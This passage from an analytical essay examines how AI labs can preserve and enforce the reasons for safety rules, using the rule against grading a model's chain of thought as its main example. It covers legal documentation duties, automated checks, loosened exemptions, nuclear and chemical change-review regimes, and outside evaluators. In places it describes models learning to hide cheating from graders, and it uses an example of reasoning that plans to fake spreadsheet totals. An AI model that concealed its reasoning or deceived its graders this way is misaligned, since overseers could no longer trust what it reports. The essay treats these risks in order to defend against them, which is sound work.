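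Anthropic keeps better records of its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the full text of goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. One goal from February 2026 was to build an internal system that would find ways around Anthropic's biological weapons filters better than the outside participants in its reward programme. The archive gives the original wording, the January 2027 deadline, the October 2026 completion date and how Anthropic tested the result, so anyone can check whether the company met the goal it originally set.

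### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring labs to record design rationale. Providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation up to date, and Annex XI lists what it must contain, including the key choices in designing and training the model and the rationale and assumptions behind them. The annex doesn't explicitly require providers to document the alternatives they rejected.

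This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk under the Act. Annex IV contains a similar requirement for AI systems in high-risk uses such as recruitment. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it.

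A lab must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request, but doesn't have to publish it. Confidentiality could make the explanations more honest, since a lab can describe its training methods without revealing them to competitors, but it also means outsiders can't compare the explanations with what the lab does. The lab also decides which choices are "key". The rule against grading a model's chain of thought should probably count as key, but the line of code that enforces it probably wouldn't.

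Companies can voluntarily follow the code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's standard documentation form covers how and why a company made its key design choices, and signatories keep old versions for ten years after releasing the model. For the most capable models, signatories also need a safety framework. Each time they update it, they must record how and why in a changelog, with a version number and date.

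California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is more useful to the public. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. Within 30 days of making a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification for the change. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million.

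SB 53 also lets a developer redact material from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. That version would help an investigator after an accident, even if the employees who wrote it had left.

SB 53 doesn't set a standard for how good a justification must be, so a single vague sentence might be enough. The law may also not cover some of the changes outsiders care about most. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and says it handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. If the duty to justify changes applies only to those documents, Anthropic could rewrite the Responsible Scaling Policy again without having to give reasons under SB 53.

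## Can automated checks hold a rule in place?

Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off on its contractor platforms even though its published reason for having them was still correct. A small program that logged in as a contractor every night and sent a request the filters should block would have revealed the problem the next morning. Such a program is an *automated check*, a test, static rule or runtime monitor that fails when something breaks a constraint.

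### Four ways to check one rule

A lab could check the rule against CoT grading in at least four ways.

| Kind of check | What it would do | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency rule | Forbid reward code from using the module that stores the reasoning | Reasoning that reaches the grader through some other module |
| Regression test | Put a marker word in the reasoning of a sample transcript, and fail if the marker reaches the grader | Environments that nobody added to the test |
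| Runtime assertion | Stop the job if a transcript on its way to a grader contains a reasoning section | Reasoning in an unusual format |
| Scan of training data | Search everything the graders received for passages of reasoning | Summaries and paraphrases of the reasoning |

The dependency rule and the regression test run before training, so they can prevent an exposure. The scan finds an exposure only after it has happened, but a lab can also run it on old training data.

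A dependency rule is a simple use of the reflexion model, which compares a system's design with its code. Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, tried the method on NetBSD, an operating system with about 250,000 lines of code. A developer who knew similar systems sketched the parts of its memory management and the calls he expected between them. He then wrote seven lines assigning source files to those parts. In twenty seconds, a tool compared his sketch with more than 15,000 calls in the code. It found unexpected calls from the file system to the pager, which moves data between memory and disk, and none of the calls he had expected in the other direction. The tool could not explain the unexpected calls. He had to study them himself before concluding that the file system used information from the pager to run more efficiently.

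In an AI lab's version, the parts might be reward code, visible transcripts and reasoning, and the design would let reward code use only the visible transcripts. ArchUnit, a library for Java programs, lets a team write this as an ordinary test:

```java
noClasses().that().resideInAPackage("..reward..")
    .should().dependOnClassesThat().resideInAPackage("..reasoning..")
    .because("models graded on reasoning can learn to hide cheating: ADR 12")
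    .check(trainingCode);
```

If the spreadsheet environment's reward code calls the reasoning module, the test fails. A sample failure message from Reflectoring, a programming blog, includes the rule, the method that broke it and the line number. The `because` clause contains the reason. VirtusLab's *Why architecture tests?* uses the clause to tell programmers what to use instead of an outdated component. An engineer who breaks the rule therefore sees the reason when the test fails, even if she has never opened an ADR. A lab that writes its training code in Python would need a similar tool for that language.

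### Violations found and violations fixed

Developers disregard most of what these tools find. Monteiro (2014), in *Erosão Arquitetural em Perspectiva*, collected 880 rules from the programming tool Eclipse, the distributed system BeeFS and the web-based system e-Pol, and examined what happened to the violations. The table's last column counts violations that Eclipse's developers deliberately removed, or that the other two teams judged to be real.

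| System | Violations found | Accepted as exceptions or left alone | Removed or judged real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse, before release 3.5 | 372 | 238 | 134 |
| Eclipse, before release 4.3 | 229 | 226 | 3 |
| BeeFS | 142 | 101 | 41 |
| e-Pol | 246 | 167 | 79 |

In most of the exceptions, the tool correctly flagged code that broke the rule as written, but the rule was too broad. In BeeFS, 53 of the 101 exceptions came from a single logging class that needed special access, and in e-Pol 81 came from test code. A team can therefore remove many of these warnings with one exemption.

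Exemptions can weaken a safety constraint, though. A lab has good reason to let its logging code read the chain of thought, so the dependency rule would need an exemption for that code. If an engineer later wrote a grader that fetched its transcripts from the logs, the grader would receive the chain of thought and the check would still pass.

Monteiro also gathered 137 explanations of why developers had broken the rules. In 68 of them, the reason given was that breaking the rule was easier than the alternatives, while only 25 involved a developer who was reportedly unaware of the rule. Some explanations fell into more than one category. This is a good argument for checks, because a better document mainly helps people who didn't know the rule. But the two causes can overlap. One Eclipse developer said that a violation had entered the code before the team had an automatic check, when the restriction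 was only a comment in the documentation.

Repairing a violation once is often not enough. Monteiro followed four other open-source systems through 19 versions and found that 11% of repaired violations came back in ArgoUML, 20% in Lucene and 23% in Sweet Home 3D. In Ant, 94% came back, mostly because its developers had undone a large restructuring. Monteiro could not tell who had brought the violations back or whether they had known about the earlier repair. A check that stays in place after the repair would catch the violations regardless.

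Many teams never run an automated check. In *On the Benefit of Automated Static Analysis*, Gleirscher, Golubitskiy and colleagues (2016) worked with five small and medium-sized companies around Munich and could check only two of five systems. Two others had no documented architecture, and the fifth connected its parts only while running, so the tool had almost no connections to examine. One organisation feared it would have to update any new documentation within months. Four of the five companies hadn't known this kind of automated checking existed.

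For the two systems Gleirscher and colleagues could check, setting up the tool took less than an hour and each analysis took under ten seconds. One system had eight forbidden connections between classes in its latest version, and the other had four. The companies rated every finding as critical, unlike the developers in Monteiro's study. The ratings probably differed because Gleirscher and colleagues had discussed each finding with the company and removed the violations it was willing to tolerate.

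*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reports from earlier research that teams underuse conformance tools and rarely fix what the tools find. Results can be better when the check runs in *continuous integration*, a system that automatically builds and tests a project as its code changes. Teams can then fix violations before each release. These studies are better at explaining why teams never adopt the tools than why they stop using them, but a weekly report in which two thirds of the findings are exceptions is easy to stop reading, while a failed test that blocks a change gets immediate attention.

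This suggests that a lab should begin with a few narrow rules that block changes, because engineers would learn to expect false alarms from a broad rule with many exceptions.

### Changing only the reasoning

Redwood Research suggested a test for chain-of-thought grading that doesn't require anyone to understand the reward code. An engineer takes a random attempt from training, changes only the chain of thought, and runs the reward code on both versions. If the reward changes, it depends on the chain of thought.

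For example, suppose a model repairs a spreadsheet and its reasoning describes an honest repair. An engineer replaces that reasoning with a passage in which the model plans to fake the totals, but leaves the spreadsheet, the model's actions and its final answer unchanged. If the score falls from 9 to 2, the grader has almost certainly read the passage.

The replacement has to be something that would change the score if the grader read it. Swapping one honest explanation for another might leave the score at 9 even if the grader read every word. So whoever writes the test needs to know why the lab has the rule.

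A language model used as a grader may also score the same transcript differently from one grading to the next. Redwood thought an automated test could probably still detect changes larger than this random variation. Suppose scores on a ten-point scale vary with a standard deviation of one point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change at the usual 5% significance level, the lab needs about 16 gradings with each version of the reasoning. To detect a change of a tenth of a point, it needs about 1,600 with each version.

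Very small effects are impractical to detect by comparing scores. In its review of OpenAI's accident, Redwood Research imagined a grader that mostly ignores the reasoning but changes its score by one point in 1% of cases. If all those changes went in the same direction, the average would move by 0.01 points, and the lab would need about 157,000 gradings of each version to detect it. The reviewer expected such an effect would probably show up in OpenAI's monitorability score if it did dangerous damage.

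The marker test handles this case much better, because it fails whenever the marker reaches the grader, however little the marker affects the grade. But if another model summarises the reasoning before grading, the summary may omit the marker and still include the plan to cheat. The reward-change test could catch that. A lab should run both tests, since neither takes many resources.

The reward-change test can also fail for a reason the lab may not mind. Suppose the reward includes a small penalty for long reasoning, to save computing power. Replacing the reasoning with a shorter passage would raise the reward, so the penalty breaks the rule as written. But the penalty is the same whether or not the model admits to cheating, so it puts much less pressure on the model to hide anything. The lab could decide to allow the penalty and use replacement passages of equal length in the test. To make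 that decision sensibly, it needs to know the reason for the rule.

Redwood's review describes OpenAI's detector only as a system that automatically detects CoT training, so it might use either of these methods or a different one. Running it on past training was a useful test because it found real cases, though it could have missed others. If it had found nothing, that could have meant the detector was broken.

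Redwood pointed out that these errors are harder to catch before training the first model, because the lab may not yet have a representative sample of its environments. An early check could still protect later models, and Redwood thought Anthropic might have protected Mythos if it had caught the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

### How many transcripts a person would have to read

A lab without a detector could have someone read a random sample of what the graders received. If a share *p* of the episodes is exposed, the chance that *n* episodes drawn independently at random all miss the problem is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 8% are exposed, a sample of 100 has about a 99.98% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of including at least one exposed episode.

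| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.4% | 76% | 213 |
| 0.2% | 18% | about 1,500 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

The 8% is Anthropic's first figure for Mythos Preview, and 1.4% and 0.2% are its later minimum estimates for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. The smaller error in Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of samples. One person could read 100 transcripts in a few days and would almost certainly notice the 8% error, but nobody is going to read the 30,000 it could take to find the smaller one.

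These figures hold even if the exposed episodes cluster in a few environments, as long as the reviewer picks each episode at random from the whole run. But reviewers may take shortcuts. Suppose a lab has 200 environments of equal size, and 16 of them (8%) expose the reasoning in every episode. A reviewer who reads 100 transcripts, ten from each of ten environments, has only about a 57% chance of finding the problem, because the other nine transcripts from an environment add almost nothing to the first.

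A reviewer can also take advantage of clustering by reading one transcript from each of the 200 environments. That sample would be certain to include the fault, because every episode in a faulty environment is exposed to it. This works even if the only faulty environment supplies just 0.01% of all episodes. It works less well if the fault appears only occasionally, for example when a transcript is unusually long.

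Errors can also cluster in time. The smaller error in Opus 4.6 was concentrated near the end of training, and Redwood suggested directing some of the auditing at especially influential stages like this. If an error affected 0.01% of all episodes and fell entirely within the last 1%, about 1% of the episodes in that stretch would be affected. Sampling around 300 of them would then give a 95% chance of including an affected one.

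The calculation holds only if the reviewer knows the rule. For a reviewer who doesn't, reading more won't help, because the 30,000th transcript will look as normal as the first. A language model could read all 30,000, but it would need to be given the rule too. One sentence explaining the rule would therefore help more than a much larger sample.

### When a check passes but the rule is broken

An empty list of violations can mean that the tool failed to read part of the code. *Architectural Debt Enforcement under Incomplete Observation* (Zhang, 2026) compared a dependency checker with a separate reference program on 240 files from four open-source projects. The two agreed perfectly on 166 files. For the other 74, the reference program could not establish what the file depended on, so there was no way to tell whether the checker was right. The reference program covered 59 of 60 files in one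 project and 13 of 60 in another. Zhang deliberately included some difficult files, so coverage of ordinary code may be better.

Zhang proposes treating an incomplete scan as a failure. For the CoT rule, this would mean reporting "40 of 40 environments checked, no exposure found" and blocking training if only 39 were checked. The program should take its list of environments from the training run. If engineers have to add each new environment to the test by hand, one who forgets to remove the reasoning may well forget to add the environment too.

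Other constraints are too vague for a program to check. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool that turns written project instructions into automated checks, and uses the code editor VS Code as an example. The tool can verify a rule about which folders a directory may contain, so it reports any breach as a definite violation. A rule against using another component's storage keys requires a judgement about which component owns what. A language model makes that judgement, and because it may be wrong, the tool only gives a warning.

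The rule "the reward must not change when only the reasoning changes" is precise enough for an automated check to block a training run that breaks it. OpenAI's public promise to avoid "strong optimization pressure" on the reasoning is too vague for that. A lab could set a numerical limit, such as 0.1% of episodes, but nobody knows whether that is safe. A note beside the limit should say that it is a guess, or later engineers may assume that somebody tested it.

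Even a precise check covers only the rule and can miss other causes of the hazard the rule was meant to prevent. For example, training a model on its answers or on an older model's transcripts may also make its reasoning less revealing, but would pass every check for CoT grading.

### How checks get loosened

A team that adds a check to old code often finds more violations than it can fix at once. ArchUnit lets the team *freeze* the existing violations by storing them in a list, so that the test fails only on new ones. When somebody fixes a violation, ArchUnit removes it from the list.

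Suppose a lab tolerates CoT exposure in three old experimental environments, A, B and C. If the check only counts violations and allows three, an engineer can repair A, break D and still pass. If the check uses a fixed list of A, B and C, somebody can repair A and break it again a year later without triggering an alarm. A list that shrinks after each repair catches both mistakes. The shrinking list gave the right answer in all 480 of Zhang's constructed scenarios, the fixed list in 420 and the count in 360. Zhang built the scenarios to include these mistakes, so the scores don't show how common the mistakes are in practice. But repaired violations did return in all four systems that Monteiro followed.

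Engineers can also add new violations to the list. The instructions for the architecture tests in Apache Flink, an open-source data-processing system, say that developers should avoid this at all costs and first try to rework the change. To record a violation anyway, they switch on a setting, rerun the tests and switch the setting off again, none of which requires them to write down a reason.

The best evidence on what happens to such exceptions comes from computer security. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) examines nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for spotting attacks in computer logs. When a rule raises too many false alarms, a maintainer adds an exclusion that makes it ignore a certain program or user. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Dhananjeyan and U estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force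 after three years.

One of the rules raises an alarm when a program reads the memory of LSASS, the part of Windows that handles logins, because attackers steal passwords that way. In November 2021, a maintainer added another program to the rule's list of exclusions. The change was one line, and in the accompanying message the maintainer wrote only that they had noticed false positives while using a product called Aurora. To remove that line safely, a later maintainer would have to find out what had caused the alarms, whether it still happened, and whether anything now depended on the exclusion.

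Many of the exclusions are probably still needed, so their long survival doesn't prove neglect. But exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the collection's only protection against a technique as on rules with a backup. This is more worrying, because it suggests that maintainers were not reviewing the riskiest exclusions first. Of the exclusions based on a file path, 64.1% would also cover an attacker with no special privileges who chose the right file name.

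Recording the reason for an exclusion is not enough to get it removed. In another SigmaHQ rule, the maintainer explained in a comment that upgrades to Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, were causing false alarms, but neither the rule nor the collection gives any condition for reconsidering the exclusion. Dhananjeyan and U observe that nobody has the task of removing an exclusion, although somebody has the task of adding it when the noise appears.

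A lab could give every exemption from a safety check an end date and an owner responsible for removing it. An exemption from the CoT check might read: "Spreadsheet environment, until 1 June, to debug strange scores. Do not use these episodes to train a model for release. Owner: head of training infrastructure." After 1 June the check would fail again, and anyone who wanted more time would have to ask the owner and give a reason.

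The test itself needs a similar note, because an engineer with a deadline can delete it as easily as she can add an exemption. If the failure message is only "marker found in input", she may decide that the test is faulty, especially if her grader works better with the full transcript. The message should include what the marker stands for (the model's private reasoning), why the grader must not receive it, and who can approve a change to the test.

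## Does a required review of changes protect earlier safety decisions?

A failing test can block a change, but someone still has to decide whether the change may go ahead. In industries where a bad change can kill people, companies make that decision through a process called *management of change*. Before anyone alters the system, someone must compare the proposed change with the written reasons for believing the system is safe. A named owner keeps those reasons up to date.

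When the engineer gave the spreadsheet environment a new transcript format, a colleague doing ordinary code review might have seen only tidy code. A reviewer required to go through the lab's safety record would find the claim that no reward depends on the model's reasoning, and would have to check whether it was still true. This requirement meets the second condition unusually well, because people look up the reason even when they don't know one exists.

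### Eight questions for a nuclear plant

Every American nuclear plant has a *final safety analysis report*, which describes the plant, its design limits and the analyses showing that it would cope with various accidents. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59 (*Changes, tests, and experiments*), requires the operator to check later changes against this report. The operator may make a change without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) only if the technical specifications in its licence stay the same and the answer to each of eight questions is no. The right-hand column below gives invented equivalents of these questions for the rule against CoT grading.

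| Would the change... | Equivalent at an AI lab |
|---|---|
| make a known type of accident more than minimally more frequent? | Is a grader more likely to receive the reasoning? |
| make important equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction? | Is the code that removes the reasoning more likely to fail? |
| make the consequences of a known accident more than minimally worse? | Would a leak affect more training episodes? |
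| make the consequences of a malfunction more than minimally worse? | Would one failure of the removal code now affect every environment? |
| make a new type of accident possible? | Could something else now teach the model to hide its reasoning? |
| make possible a malfunction with a new result? | Could the removal code now delete the answer and keep the reasoning? |
| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material? | Does it relax a fixed limit, such as zero exposed episodes? |
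| depart from the method used in the safety analysis? | Does it change how the lab measures monitorability? |

The last question matters because an operator can make a plant look safer by changing only the calculation. An operator may alter its method without approval only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, or if it switches to a method that the NRC has approved for the purpose. OpenAI's new way of scoring monitorability would probably have needed approval under such a rule, because it removed an apparent decline late in training. OpenAI had a good statistical reason for the new method, but another lab could make the same kind of change merely because it disliked its old score.

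If every answer is no, the operator still has to write down why. It must keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. It has to keep records of changes to procedures for only five years, which seems too short, since people may follow a procedure for much longer.

The operator compares each change with the safety report as updated by earlier changes. This helps keep the report current, but ten changes could each add a minimal risk and pass, even if nobody would have accepted the combined risk. The fixed limits on the barriers guard against some of this. The NRC has also considered revising the rules more broadly, and it says an executive order of May 2025 requires a wholesale revision of its regulations, so the questions may change.

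### Five points for a chemical plant

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a looser rule for American chemical plants. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets employers make changes without a regulator's permission. Before a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any changes to operating procedures, how long the change will last, and who has to authorise it.

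Even this would probably have delayed Debian's edit to OpenSSL. Roeckx had a technical reason for the edit but, by his own account, did not know how it would affect the random number generator. Somebody filling in a form with a space for the effect on safety would have had to find out more.

Employers must also keep a record of the reasons needed for such a review. For each process, they must write down safe upper and lower limits for things like temperature and pressure, and the consequences of going outside them, in the same document. If a change makes this information wrong, the employer must correct it. Employees also have a right to see the hazard analyses.

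A team must also re-examine each hazard analysis at least every five years, even if nobody has proposed a change. A reason can go out of date while the system stays the same. When the hospital bought its drug at double strength, nobody changed the infusion pump, so a review triggered by changes to the pump would not have happened.

The OSHA rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning a replacement that satisfies the design specification. Without this exemption, a plant would need a full review to replace a worn valve with an identical one. But if the specification is incomplete, an unsafe change can skip review. For example, if it gives the valve's size and pressure rating but not its metal, a new valve could satisfy it and then corrode. Similarly, an AI lab might treat a newer grader as a replacement in kind because it accepts the same transcripts and returns the same kind of score. If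 the old grader ignored reasoning that leaked into the transcripts and the new one doesn't, the leak would matter much more.

Changes in staff can require a review too. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, from the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes a 2009 OSHA memorandum under which a merger, reorganisation or budget cut may require one if it affects the process or its safety procedures. This protects directly against knowledge vaporization, because the company has to ask what a departing team knows before it leaves. The protection may not be widely used, though. The firm's writer was willing to bet that fewer than one in ten safety and personnel specialists had read the memorandum.

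### Who keeps the reasons?

A nuclear plant can run for longer than an engineer's career, and sometimes outlast the company that designed it. The companies that design and supply a reactor at first know most of the reasons for its particular pumps, margins and limits. The operator is responsible for the reactor's safety, and may be modifying the reactor decades later without those companies' help.

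An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency addressed this problem in *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (2003), usually called INSAG-19. It proposed a *design authority*, a formally designated group inside the operating company that is responsible for the safety of the design. The World Nuclear Association's *Design Knowledge and Design Change Management in the Operation of Nuclear Fleets* explains that the agency's safety standards now require operators to have such a group. Nuclear Engineering International describes the authority's purpose as ensuring that the design knowledge needed to operate, maintain and modify the plant is available.

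The design authority has to be able to find the document that explains a limit and understand it well enough to say whether a proposed change is safe. It can ask outside designers for help with particular parts, but it keeps overall responsibility.

Nuclear Engineering International expected the requirement to be hard on new and small operators, especially those that buy a finished plant. The leading AI labs are in a better position, because they design their own models and the engineers who wrote the training code often still work there. They may be weaker on what they buy, so a lab that gets training environments from a supplier needs someone who knows how those environments pass transcripts to a grader.

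Redwood Research suspected that Anthropic had no one responsible for keeping the chain of thought out of rewards across all its training environments. A design authority with the power to refuse an environment would fill that gap. A lab would also need to protect that authority during reorganisations. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Even a reorganisation that keeps every member of such a team can leave others unsure who may approve an exception.

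### When the plant no longer matches its documents

The 50.59 rule was in force throughout one of its best-known failures. For years, the operator of the three-reactor Millstone plant in Connecticut moved all the fuel in Unit 1 to a storage pool during refuelling, although the plant's safety analysis treated moving about a third as normal. The pool's cooling system therefore had to remove more heat than the analysis assumed for a routine refuelling. George Galatis, an engineer at the company, spent a long time trying to get this corrected.

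By the spring of 1996 all three reactors had stopped, and further inspections found many more places where the plant did not match its documents. The NRC required an independent team to verify the company's corrections before any restart. Unit 3 returned to service in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, but Unit 1 never ran again. In October 1996, the NRC asked every other operator to explain how it knew its plant matched its design basis, the recorded functions and limits the design depends on. The two reactors at the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan shut down in 1997 after an inspection raised doubts about their design, and neither restarted until 2000.

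Recovering a lost design basis is slow because engineers have to compare the equipment with the drawings and redo any calculations they can't find or trust. If a chemical plant's original technical information no longer exists, OSHA's rule allows the employer to work it out again as part of a hazard analysis. A reconstructed reason can show whether a limit is safe today, but it may miss something the original designers knew. Reconstructing it also takes far more work than keeping the original would have.

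A rule about changes protects a plant only if somebody recognises that a change has happened. Millstone's refuelling practice had become routine, and people don't usually ask permission for routine work. Operators and the regulator also disagreed about what the rule required. In *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (Thompson, 1997), a senior NRC official asked to publish draft guidance for comment, partly to clarify matters on which industry practice differed from what NRC staff expected.

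The NRC then proposed clearer wording in *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1998) and amended the regulation in a final rule with the same title (1999). Under the old wording, an operator needed approval if a change might increase the probability of an accident at all. Almost any change might do that, so a strict reading was hard to follow. The new wording, "more than a minimal increase", requires more judgement, but operators can apply it.

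NASA kept a database of lessons from earlier projects, including failures, for engineers on later ones to consult. In 2002, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that NASA's managers did not routinely share such lessons. Managers blamed a lack of time and a feeling that the agency did not tolerate mistakes. Ten years later, NASA's inspector general found that project managers still seldom searched the database or added to it.

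The audits are good evidence that people will neglect a record if their work doesn't require them to open it. They don't prove that the knowledge was lost, because some of those managers may have learned the same lessons by talking to colleagues. OSHA's rule requires a hazard analysis to cover earlier incidents that could have led to a catastrophe, so the team has to look for them. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now investigates every failure of its safeguards, whether or not it did harm. The findings will help later engineers much more if somebody has to read them before approving a related change.

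### What reviewers see at AI labs

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, may examine decisions at each stage from research to public release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group's job was to read one report on a model's dangerous capabilities and another on its safeguards, including how OpenAI had designed them and checked that they worked. The group then made a recommendation, and the company's leaders took the final decision.

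The group therefore sees at least some of the reasons for the safeguards, but it is less clear how much it sees of what has changed since the last review. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI checks the alerts from the period of staff use of its most capable models for changes in the model's behaviour. This comparison is sensible, but it starts from the model's behaviour rather than from changes to its training. OpenAI found no easily measurable effect when graders read the reasoning of GPT-5.4 Thinking, so a review of that model's behaviour could easily have missed the mistake. A reviewer with a list of changes to the training code would have had a better chance of catching it.

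In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting embedded outside evaluators help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as completed models (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The following month, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space, and almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work and wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does.

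METR was already judging Anthropic's reasons in May 2026, when it concluded that part of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). That part concerned the danger that AI could speed up AI research, and it relied on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed, a weakness that nobody could have found by testing the finished model.

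Anthropic shared a private version of its August report and extensive other data with METR for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published the review in November, sixteen weeks after 15 July, whereas a reactor operator that needs the NRC's approval for a change has to get it before making the change.

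Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of important evidence it couldn't discuss, which is much better than leaving readers to guess. But if the evaluators who saw that evidence move to other jobs, their successors will need Anthropic's permission to see it.

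Gyges objects that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre with some lab staff. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but friendships are harder to rule out. The objection about authority is the most serious, because METR can criticise a training run but can't forbid it. Still, a reviewer without a veto can be useful if it can ask the right questions and publish unwelcome answers. In 2025, METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its account of how it had trained Claude Opus 4.

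OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. They will see more than a finished model, and the protocols provide for discussions with employees, who may know reasons that nobody wrote down. The scope they agree with OpenAI will determine whether they learn why it made a particular training decision or how the code has changed since.

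Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, companies also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. An auditor required to check only that a safety team exists and that a model passed its tests would learn little about why the lab made its rules. If labs had to keep a list of safety constraints and every exception to them, the auditor could compare that list with the code.

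### Reviewing thousands of small changes

The obvious objection to required review is that it takes too long. Operators of a nuclear plant can wait months for an answer, but engineers at an AI lab change its training code all day. Suppose they make 1,000 changes a week, and properly comparing each one with the safety record takes two hours. Reviewing every change would take 2,000 hours a week, or the full-time work of 50 people, and engineers would soon find ways around the review.

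Commercial pressure also affects labs' existing reviews. In April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, the company's chief of preparedness, said that automation had helped it find "a good balance". OpenAI's framework justifies the automation on the reasonable grounds that the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. But running more tests on a model doesn't show whether a change has contradicted an earlier safety decision.

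It would be better to review changes according to their risk, as nuclear operators do. In NRC's *Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), the regulator's guidance to its inspectors, some changes need a recorded evaluation, and some of those also need prior approval. Other changes need neither. At an AI lab, a change to the colour of a graph could go through ordinary code review. A change to code that handles transcripts would need a written comparison with the safety record, and a change to a safety rule, its test or its exemptions would need the owner's approval. If 3% of the 1,000 weekly changes needed the two-hour comparison, the comparisons would take 60 hours a week, or the working time of one and a half full-time employees.

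OpenAI already sorts individual actions in a similar way. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company generally requires staff who use Codex, its programming assistant, to turn on Auto-Review, a program that looks for potentially dangerous operations and sends them back to the user.

When engineers sort changes by risk, one who doesn't know that a line matters will call a change to it harmless. Roeckx might well have done so. A lab can reduce this problem by having software select changes for review based on which files they touch, so that nobody has to recognise the danger first. The lab would also have to review every new environment, because an engineer who writes her own transcript code may not touch any of the listed files.

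Reviewers could then test the sorting by examining a random sample of the changes it let through. If 1% of those changes deserved a full review, a weekly sample of 50 would have about a 40% chance of including at least one, and nearly a 90% chance over four weeks. That is a modest amount of work at 1,000 changes a week. If AI agents raised the number to 10,000, the 3% needing a full comparison would alone occupy 15 people.

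## What changes when AI agents write most of the code?

AI models now write most of the code at the labs that build them. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. That spring, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AI was writing roughly 80% of his company's code (The Next Web, *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code*, 2026). In April, Google's chief executive said AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated*, 2026).

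These are the companies' own figures, and all three sell coding tools. But even if the true shares were half as large, they would change who needs the reason for a safety rule. An *agent*, a model that edits files and runs commands with little supervision, now often decides whether to delete a puzzling line of code.

### More changes than people can read

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that changes to Anthropic's monorepo, a single repository that many projects share, rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September. If 3% of those changes needed a two-hour comparison with the safety record, the work would occupy 225 people full-time. The real share should be smaller, because most of the changes probably have nothing to do with how models are trained. But ten reviewers could compare only 40 changes a day, or about one in every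 750.

The best account of how this pressure affects review comes from outside the labs. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of *pull requests* (proposed code changes) they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 to 44.3. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

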